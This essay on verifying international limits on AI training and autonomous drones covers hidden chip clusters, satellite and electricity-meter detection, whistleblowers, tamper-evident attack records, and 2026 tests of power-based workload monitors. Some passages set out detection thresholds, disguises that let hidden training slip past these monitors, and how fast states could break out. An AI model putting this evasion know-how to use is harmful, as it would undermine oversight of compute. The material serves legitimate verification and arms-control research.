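A random check can show that a listed chip is missing, but it can't reveal a chip that was never on the list. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to search buildings instead of records. They would also have to find nearly all of the chips, because a cheat needs to hide only enough for one violation. Even tanks and artillery are hard to count when they are undeclared. The United States, for example, at first overestimated how much equipment the Soviet Union had failed to declare.

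### The problem with no last resort

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, someone must be monitoring them. In their July 2026 paper they divide the work into three problems:

- Preventing escape means stopping people from using monitored chips for banned work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
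- Detecting hidden capacity means finding the existing chips that nobody declared.

They think governments could already police monitored sites and track new chips, because inspectors have a last resort in both cases. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre if they can't tell what it is doing, and halt production at a factory if they can't follow its output. Neither step helps with a building that nobody knows about.

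If tracking new chips works, the only hidden chips will be ones that existed when the agreement began, and most of those would wear out within several years. This helps somewhat if a violation takes many years, but much less if it takes a few weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten then sort the measures in eight published proposals under the three problems. Four of the proposals, including MIRI's, set limits on training, and the other four are studies of verification methods. Seven of the eight would put inspectors inside data centres. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, and aircraft, electricity monitoring and whistleblower protection each appear in five. Aguirre's proposal and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues have no measures listed under hidden capacity.

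That last finding is a little harsh on Al Ramiah and colleagues. They do provide for challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious places), but Koopmanschap and Barten count these as a way to police monitored sites. Even so, most proposals cover watching known chips in far more detail than finding unknown ones. Progress on detection may be harder, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should all switch to it.

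### From sales records to buildings

A search for undeclared chips would naturally start with sales records. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Owners* is the most detailed public attempt to match the world's AI chips to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners.

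Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could also trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

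Epoch AI's chip counts put a weaker limit on the number of undeclared chips than they seem to. Epoch doesn't visit sites to count chips, and its figure for China leaves out smuggled ones, which other Epoch research puts at about 660,000. The data presumably lists those chips under whoever first bought them, so a chip can be missing even if the data names its owner. A government that planned to cheat could also take chips from a company whose holdings Epoch had already counted.

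Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show which buildings they are in. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located sites that held only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. That share has probably risen. Epoch now covers 96 data centres, and the five largest by computing power together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, although the world's stock has also grown.

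Epoch finds these sites through building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to its methodology, analysts can use sharp images to identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units, and sometimes the fans on each unit. From that they estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Images can also help check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. But the sites Epoch tracks are huge, and their owners applied for permits and often issued press releases, so Epoch's success with them is only weak evidence that anyone could find a small site that someone wants to hide.

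### What inspectors could see from outside

Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a large cluster needs cooling equipment that is easy to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this equipment becomes harder to spot as clusters get smaller. The power figure for the largest cluster in this table is scaled up proportionally from their figures.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How detectable |
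|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign from outside |

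A cluster of 10,000 AI chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, because they are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. It uses air-cooled chillers instead, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would still show only an ordinary exterior.

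The evidence for a detection threshold of 10 MW comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show that detection fails at 10 MW rather than at, say, 5 MW. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to judge because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total sample size.

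They also do not say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would give inspectors 59,000 false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one open-source analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with methods they don't publish. Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

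Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024 from a different argument. They judged that a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about 6 MW, if it already had the chips. They therefore recommended tracking chips rather than relying on searches for buildings. Tracking chips would also waste less effort, because more than 80% of data centres' electricity at the time went to work other than AI.

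### How soon a hidden cluster could break the ban

Whether it matters that inspectors would miss a cluster of 1,000 chips depends on what 1,000 chips can do. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need four years to reach MIRI's proposed training ban. This table gives the times for larger clusters, and for the higher ban in the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues:

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre, Miotti) |
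|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | Under eight months |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | Under eight months | 640 years |

Satellites could probably detect violations of a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because breaking it within a year would take at least 64,000 H100s, and a single site of that size would be difficult to hide. They would probably miss violations of a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break that ban in just over three weeks, perhaps before analysts had compared two sets of monthly images. A site with 100 chips would take longer, but inspectors would have almost nothing to look for from outside. Splitting the work between sites over the internet would make each site even smaller.

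Finding the site afterwards would be of limited use, because by then the owner could have copied the finished model elsewhere.

One small violation would not necessarily be a disaster. MIRI's ban has a safety margin, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP might produce a model weaker than those people can already download. But an owner who wasn't caught could keep going, and ten months after the start, the site with 1,000 chips would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

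### What electricity records could add

Koopmanschap and Barten are pessimistic about finding small clusters by their electricity use. A load of 100 kW is normal for a medium-sized business, and the United States has millions of those. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful, because the timing of the load can reveal a cluster even when the size of the load does not.

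Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes. That would stand out on a household meter, so Parshall rules out homes and looks at businesses. Most businesses use far more electricity by day than at night, so their average load is about half their peak. AI chips used for training run around the clock, so their average load is close to their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had an average above 90% of the peak in a typical month.

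The United States has about 492,000 commercial buildings with loads above 50 kW. If the sample is representative, fewer than 4,000 of them have such a flat pattern of electricity use, and inspectors could visit all of those in a year. The sample wasn't random, but a simulation meant to represent the whole country contained even fewer. So a small cluster that has its own meter and isn't disguised would be much easier to find than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest.

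Utilities have already done something similar. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, close to the load of a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each area with the power recorded on customers' meters. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

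A cluster on the premises of a larger business is harder to find, because both use the same meter. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster. Inspectors would have to visit these at random and hope to find one cluster that belonged to a larger network:

| Secret training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
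|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

The first two rows are Parshall's estimates, and the last applies the same method to MIRI's ban. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger violations are easier to catch because they need more sites, and discovering any one of them could expose the rest. With only two clusters to find, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of all the candidates. (These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips.)

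This method depends on accurate meter records and on clusters that draw their power from the grid. A government could use it to catch private violators on its own territory. It would be much less useful against another government, which could alter the records or power a hidden site with its own generators. The United States and China would therefore still need another way to check on each other.

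### What people could reveal

Any of the people who buy undeclared chips, install them or decide how to use them might reveal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, so governments could start them long before secure chips or monitoring devices are ready.

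It is unclear how well whistleblowing and interviews would work. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well people can lie. An interviewer might notice that a purchasing manager and a technician give different accounts of where a shipment went, but a small team could agree on a story beforehand.

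A simple calculation shows why the size of the team matters. Suppose that each person who knows about a site has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^(number of people),

which is about 10% for five people, 64% for 50 and nearly 100% for 500. The 2% is invented, and real decisions aren't independent, because a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families. Still, a data centre with hundreds of builders and staff is much more exposed than a room that three people know about.

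Repairs also bring people to a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a training run at Meta in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need far less chip time, so at the same failure rate per chip it would suffer only about 11 interruptions, whether 10,000 chips did the work in two days or 100 did it in eight months. Maintenance is therefore a serious problem for anyone hiding a very large run, but it would hardly expose a run just above MIRI's limit. Parshall points out that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice an unusual installation.

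*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at what makes people come forward, using cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. It recommends paying whistleblowers, protecting them, letting them report anonymously and advising them before they decide whether to report. A whistleblower programme also needs enough staff and money to handle the reports it receives. These recommendations are useful for designing a programme, but the cases cover only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others kept quiet. Whistleblowers are also much harder to protect when their own government runs the secret site.

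*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes more aggressive measures. Investigators could pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as buyers of its chips, to see who was willing to take part. World leaders could declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offence, even for someone following orders. This would give a nervous engineer a reason to refuse, though it wouldn't verify anything.

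A tip or a gap in the sales records is of little use unless inspectors can follow it up, which is the purpose of a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. In almost 30 years, no member has requested one. Governments may fear being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or being asked to open one of their own secret sites in return.

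The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues may make such inspections harder to obtain, because the agreement's council would have to approve each one. The United States or China could apparently veto a search of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a country might refuse because the building contained an unrelated military secret. The other countries would then have to decide whether to abandon the agreement over a suspicion.

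### Drones in storage

Chips have to run to be dangerous, and running them takes electricity and produces heat, while a drone stored in a crate uses no power and gives off no heat. A 12-metre container, which can hold a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, has room for more than 2,000 small boxed quadcopters and would look like any other container from the outside. Drone batteries lose capacity over a few years, however, so an unmaintained stock becomes less useful.

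Satellites can help monitor large factories. Analysts have used commercial images to follow the growth of Russia's main Shahed plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Such images can show new production halls and workers' housing, and sometimes launch sites for long-range drones. But they can't show how many drones leave the plant each day, and they are little use for finding a workshop that makes quadcopters in a rented room.

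Purchase records could help inspectors find undeclared drones. A quadcopter uses four motors, so a country that bought 400,000 motors of the right type and declared 60,000 quadcopters would have enough left for another 40,000. Inspectors could ask what happened to the remaining motors. The country might have a good answer, such as repairs, but in wartime it could simply blame combat losses.

Inspectors inside a factory could compare its declared output with its deliveries of parts, its working hours and the number of test flights. If a production line could build 500 drones a day and the owner declared 100, inspectors would have reason to investigate. Like a register, this check would work better for long-range drones than for small quadcopters, because inspectors would also need to find any new workshops making quadcopters.

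Even a small number of hidden drones can cause serious military losses. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian military airfields with 117 drones that its security service had concealed in trucks, inside wooden cabins whose roofs opened by remote control. One of the airfields, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 hit and about 10 destroyed, which would still be a severe loss because Russia no longer makes most of these bombers.

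Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the preparations had taken more than 18 months. Russia's security services failed to stop them, even though they had police powers across the country and good reason to expect sabotage during a war. International inspectors would have fewer powers, and if the stock belonged to the country they were inspecting, that country's police would be helping to hide it.

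The attack used 117 drones, which Ukraine's factories could make in less than half an hour at their average 2024 rate. If an army declared a stock of 84,000 drones, a counting error of only 0.15% would be larger than the number used in the attack. No plausible ceiling would be low enough to prevent such an operation, and Ukraine could have carried it out with drones it had declared. Shelters and better guards would do more than a limit on numbers to protect valuable targets from small raids.

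The attack is weaker evidence about whether anyone could hide the large stocks a ceiling would be meant to prevent. Ukraine used a separate pilot for each drone, according to Zelensky, and its targets were parked aircraft, not people spread across a city. A force of 10,000 drones would be about 85 times as large as Ukraine's. Even without pilots, it would need many more trucks and storage sites, which would give drivers and neighbours far more chances to notice it.

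## When software changes what a device does

Even if inspectors counted every drone and AI chip, they would not know what the devices were for. A drone that a pilot steers today may choose its own targets after a software update. A chip used to answer customers' questions during the day can be used to train a new model at night. To enforce a limit on autonomous weapons or on training runs, inspectors need either a way to check what each device does or a rule that counts devices by what they could do.

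### Armed drones that software can convert

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign against autonomous weapons. They argue that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. A ban that still allowed remotely controlled weapons would be much harder to verify. If a drone can already find and track targets and waits only for a person's order to attack, an army could remove the need for that order by "throwing a (software) switch". Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that the software has no such option, and they expect governments to find the attempt far too intrusive.

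They were more hopeful about detecting development. A powerful autonomous weapon must be tested extensively while operating autonomously, and such a large test programme is hard to hide. That argument has weakened since 2013, because an army at war can test new software in combat, among thousands of ordinary drone flights. Russia seems to have done this with the V2U, the drone in which Ukraine's military intelligence found an NVIDIA Jetson computer.

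### What the parts of the V2U reveal

Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The main evidence comes from V2U drones that Ukrainian specialists examined. Drones from June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator could have controlled them. Drones from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They relied on onboard sensors, including a laser altimeter for flying low without GPS, and on the Jetson, which reportedly ran a freely available program for recognising objects in images.

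If a drone has no receiver, nobody on the ground can pick its target after launch. That alone doesn't make it autonomous, since a cruise missile doesn't need a link either. The V2U's computer and recognition software suggest that it picks its own targets.

Its behaviour is weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so a person may have been involved. Footage can also mislead. After a Lancet, another Russian drone, hit a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists judged from the footage that a person had probably steered the final approach, even though the Lancet has AI guidance.

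Treaty inspectors could open a sample of drones in a depot and look for the same parts. The lack of a communications link would be good evidence that no person controls the drone in flight. But a working link wouldn't show that a person makes the decisions, since a government that expected inspectors could leave the modems in. The airframe doesn't help much either, because Russian engineers also made a reconnaissance version of the V2U by replacing the warhead with extra batteries and adding a parachute, and they could presumably reverse the change.

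### A sealed record of each attack

Because inspecting software would not work, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks instead. Their scheme has five steps:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves what was on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device with published hardware and software, which they call a "glass box", stores the time and a hash of this record. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, its hash no longer matches.
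3. Another glass box on the weapon notes when the weapon fires, and stores the hash that the console sends it.
4. Inspectors from a treaty body periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work. The state keeps the original records.
5. If someone alleges that an attack was autonomous, the state produces the record, and the treaty body compares it with the hash.

The hashes reveal nothing useful about the attacks, so a state could hand them over even during a war. They are also small. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for 2.2 million attacks, one for every drone that Ukraine made in 2024, would take up about 70 megabytes. The video would take up far more, but the state would store that itself.

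A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored its hash. The two boxes together also show that the console and the weapon were in contact, and that the order came before the shot. But a match doesn't prove that the record was accurate when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The record would also still match if an operator approved every target the software suggested without properly examining it.

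The scheme also can't show that a weapon has no autonomous mode. A drone might make a hundred properly recorded attacks and switch to choosing its own targets the next day. The scheme records only attacks, so it could help enforce a rule on use but could not verify a limit on how many autonomous weapons a state holds. In another article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the risk of exposure should deter states from cheating, especially alongside routine inspections and national intelligence. This is plausible for a government that wants to stay in the treaty, but much less so for one that plans a single decisive attack and doesn't mind being found out afterwards.

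The design suits large drones that fire missiles and return to base better than the cheap one-way drones that armies now use in bulk. The console sends its hash to the weapon just after the attack, but by then a one-way drone has destroyed itself and its glass box. Investigators would still have the console's half of the evidence. They would have neither half for an unregistered drone, and would first have to prove whose it was.

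### Keeping the computer away from the trigger

Stuart Russell wants remotely piloted weapons to be built with no connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuits. The computer could help fly the drone, but the pilot's order to drop a grenade would have to reach the release mechanism by a separate route. Even if new software made the drone better at finding targets, the software could not fire at them.

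Russell explained the reasoning to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He agreed that it would be "really difficult" to stop an army from reprogramming all its drones as soon as the inspectors had left. With a physical gap in the wiring, new software alone would not be enough. Inspectors could check for the gap by examining a random sample of drones, without seeing any code. An army could still add the missing connection, but technicians would have to open every drone, whereas a software update can reach thousands at once.

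A physical gap gives much less protection with one-way drones. Many of them explode on impact, so software that steers an armed drone determines what the drone destroys, even if the software has no connection to the detonator. The gap would help only if the pilot had to arm the warhead close to the target, but then jamming could stop the attack. Armies put guidance computers in drones largely to prevent that. On Russia's cheap Molniya drones, Bondar reports, the pilot picks a target and the onboard computer can finish the attack if the link fails. Russell's rule would make Molniyas much easier to stop by jamming, so an army that relies on them would probably refuse it.

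Russell also suggested that the number of piloted weapons should roughly match the number of piloting stations. A factory that made 100,000 drones and only 50 stations would look suspicious. But armies use up drones much faster than stations. An army that flies 6,000 drones a day, with each pilot flying six and each drone waiting two weeks before use, would have 84,000 drones but need only 1,000 stations. A ratio of 84 to one would be normal for that army but might point to a planned swarm in an army at peace. Inspectors would need to know how quickly an army uses its drones to interpret the ratio.

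### Checking what a declared chip is doing

A chip register has a similar gap, because it records where chips are but not what they compute. This matters for any agreement that, like the MIRI draft, would ban new training but let people keep using existing models, because the same staff can train a new model or run an existing one on the same chips in the same building.

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check both that the work an owner declares is real and follows the rules, and that the chips aren't also doing something else. Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task. Each of the six layers of verification could in principle do both checks alone, so using several would protect against the failure of any one.

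| Layer | What it observes | New equipment | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data behind each result | Probably new chips | Limited versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps, and redesigned networking hardware for the strongest version | Needs substantial research and engineering |
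| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and other signals | Sensors, and separate computers that inspectors trust | Needs substantial research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | None | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | None | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | None | Already in use for other treaties; reliability unclear |

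Inspectors would learn the most from security features in the chips. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model. But individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of chips from leading companies. Owners can't fix many hardware flaws after manufacture, so they might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

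A more ambitious version would make chips block forbidden work, for example by slowing down unless they regularly received a signed permit. This is the closest equivalent to Russell's gap, because it builds the limit into the hardware. But whoever issued the permits could cripple another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

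Owners could add taps and sensors to chips they already have. A tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would look for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Inspectors would use the sensors to compare the total amount of computation with the amount the declared jobs should need. They would also rerun random pieces of those jobs on computers they trust, to check that the owner didn't make the jobs up.

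Sensors leave a margin of error, and a lot of training can fit inside it. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s running at half speed, and that inspectors can account for 95% of the computation. The missing 5% is equal to 500 chips, which would need

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (500 × 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 4.1 million seconds,

or about 47 days, to reach MIRI's proposed training ban. Baker and colleagues accept a margin like this because they are concerned with uses that take thousands of chips for several months. Their methods fit a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP much better than one at 10²⁴.

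They expect that someone could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, inspectors would depend mostly on the people who work on large AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, for example, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Future projects could involve fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

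Researchers have since tested whether a chip's power use reveals what it is doing. The simplest method uses readings that chips already report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings to recognise training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy was much lower against the hardest disguise they tested, and an owner who controls the software could also falsify the readings.

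Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training a model from running one, and both from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's numbers, which it never does when running a finished model.

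They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The program caught nearly all the training under three of the disguises but missed a sizeable share under the fourth until they added a rule aimed at the update step. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results are encouraging, but a government would have more time and skill to hide its work than two researchers did.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used a program that learned only what the declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. This makes disguise harder, because hidden training has to resemble the declared work closely, not just look unlike training. On one H200, the program detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

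Such an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared, not that the chip was training anything. The monitor signaled an alarm almost constantly during harmless work that Kimpson had not declared. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the declared work. If an owner tampers with it, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to supervise the recording and to test the monitor with known training.

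Kimpson tested only one chip. If each of 100,000 chips in a data centre produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as should happen during a large training run, but Kimpson didn't test this. His model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. The false alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

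One meter for the whole building would need far less equipment. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results in a cycle of about one second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in most five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise needed nearly twice as much computation, or more.

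These results come from simulated power data, and the main training run accounted for 90% of the computing load. They provide little evidence about whether the meter could detect a small run in a large data centre, which would matter for a ban with a threshold as low as MIRI's. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also set off the meter. Still, the 2026 tests make the sensor layer look more practical than it did in July 2025. A trial in a working data centre whose owner is trying to cheat would be much stronger evidence.

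### Counting by capability or by use

If inspectors could reliably see what every device was doing, an agreement could count only the devices set up for the restricted use. Otherwise, it has to count every device capable of that use, which can be a much larger number.

A hypothetical army has 100,000 armed drones. Pilots fly 60,000 of them by video link, and these have no computer that could recognise a target. Another 35,000 have a computer that can finish an attack on a target the pilot has picked, and that could choose targets itself after a software update. The remaining 5,000 already choose their own targets. A hypothetical company has 20,000 H100s, of which 18,000 run finished models for customers and 2,000 train new ones.

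| | Total | Set up for the restricted use | Capable of it after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | 100,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| H100s | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If the treaty counts autonomous weapons by use, the army has 5,000, well under a ceiling of 10,000. If it counts them by capability, the army has 40,000 and must scrap or rebuild 30,000 drones, most of which are directed by a pilot. But the count by use could also rise to 40,000 overnight, without the army adding any drones.

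The company's position is similar. Its 2,000 training chips, running at half speed, would take about 117 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If it switched all 20,000 chips to training, it would take 12 days. A limit of 5,000 that counted every chip capable of training would prevent this, but the company would have to give up 15,000 chips, and its customers would lose most of the service they rely on.

Counting chips by use would spare the customers but put the company under constant monitoring. The company would have to declare each type of work and let inspectors record what it looks like when it runs on the chips. This would be much harder for a cloud provider with thousands of customers who change their programs every week than for a company that runs one chatbot. Each false alarm could also lead to questions about confidential work.

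A capability rule also has to specify how much conversion a device can need and still count as capable. If the rule includes drones that need a small computer added, as well as those that need only a software update, it covers all 100,000 of the army's drones and many civilian ones. Russell noted in 2022 that commercial drones could already follow a particular person, which is useful for filming a cyclist but would also be useful in an attack. A possession limit that counted every such drone would affect many film crews and hobbyists who have no interest in weapons.

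States would argue over whether to count weapons by use or by capability, much as they would over the weights in a swarm score. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. A use-based rule would exclude these drones because a pilot picks the target. A strict capability rule might include them all, even though their software follows contrast and movement and can't tell a tank from a truck. Russia would presumably insist on counting by use, while an opponent with simpler drones would prefer to count by capability.

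For chips, an agreement can combine the two rules. The MIRI draft uses capability to decide which clusters inspectors monitor, then restricts what those clusters may do. A company could keep all 20,000 chips if it accepted monitoring. This is reasonable for machines that stay in one building and have a permanent power supply that inspectors can meter.

Nobody can continuously monitor a drone in a crate or over a battlefield, so a limit on autonomous weapons would probably have to count them by what they can do. It could exempt drones that have Russell's physical gap and need a pilot to arm them near the target. If the invented army rebuilt its 35,000 computer-guided drones that way, its total would fall from 40,000 to 5,000, but the rebuilt drones would be easier to jam.

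## Breakout time and the reasons rivals accept or refuse a limit

A government that trusted the count would still want to know how quickly a rival could exceed the limit after deciding to break it. For a limit on numbers, this breakout time is

breakout time = (dangerous number − permitted number) ÷ monthly production.

A verified count gives security if the breakout time is longer than the time other states need to notice the breach and respond.

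### Breakout times for drones and chips

Ukraine's drone output in 2024 works out at about 183,000 a month. The 4.5 million drones its defence ministry planned to buy in 2025 come to 375,000 a month. If a treaty let a state with factories like these keep 100,000 drones, its breakout time would depend on how many drones were dangerous, which nobody knows:

| Dangerous number | At 183,000 a month | At 375,000 a month |
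|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17 days | 8 days |
| 500,000 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 months | 2.4 months |

If states exchanged data once a year, as they did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a cheating state could finish any of these breakouts between two declarations. Updates every 90 days would come too late for all but one of them.

A rival with equally large factories could start building as soon as it noticed the cheating. The cheat's lead would be its monthly production multiplied by the delay. At 183,000 drones a month, that is about 550,000 if the rival takes 90 days to notice, but only 42,000 if it takes a week. A rival without such factories could not catch up and would have to respond in some other way.

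Breakout time depends on how many drones factories could make, which may be much higher than the number they are making. Limiting production to 10,000 a month would lengthen the time needed to reach 500,000 drones from about two months to 40, but only if the factories could not speed up. If they met the limit by working one day a week, a country could break out almost as fast as before, so the treaty would also have to close production lines.

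Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, chipmakers would sell about 30 million in 2026, or 2.5 million a month. Suppose a treaty let each state have one million, and having two million would be dangerous. A state at the limit would need four months to break out if it received a tenth of world output, and 12 days if it somehow received all of it.

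New chips also need buildings and electricity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. Construction time is a better guide than chip output to how soon a state could use a large new stock of chips.

Neither figure applies to a state that already has the chips. The MIRI draft doesn't cap the number of monitored chips, so a state could be allowed far more than the dangerous number. Its government could expel the inspectors and start training that day. With 100,000 H100s running at half speed, it would pass the compute threshold for MIRI's proposed training ban in under six hours. Only a way to disable the chips remotely, such as making them need regular signed permits to keep running, could prevent that, and Finke assumes that no such system exists yet.

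### Why inspections can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely limit their weapons. A state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors might also learn where its defences are weak. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal.

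They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state might secretly arm while another watches. If there are no inspections, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

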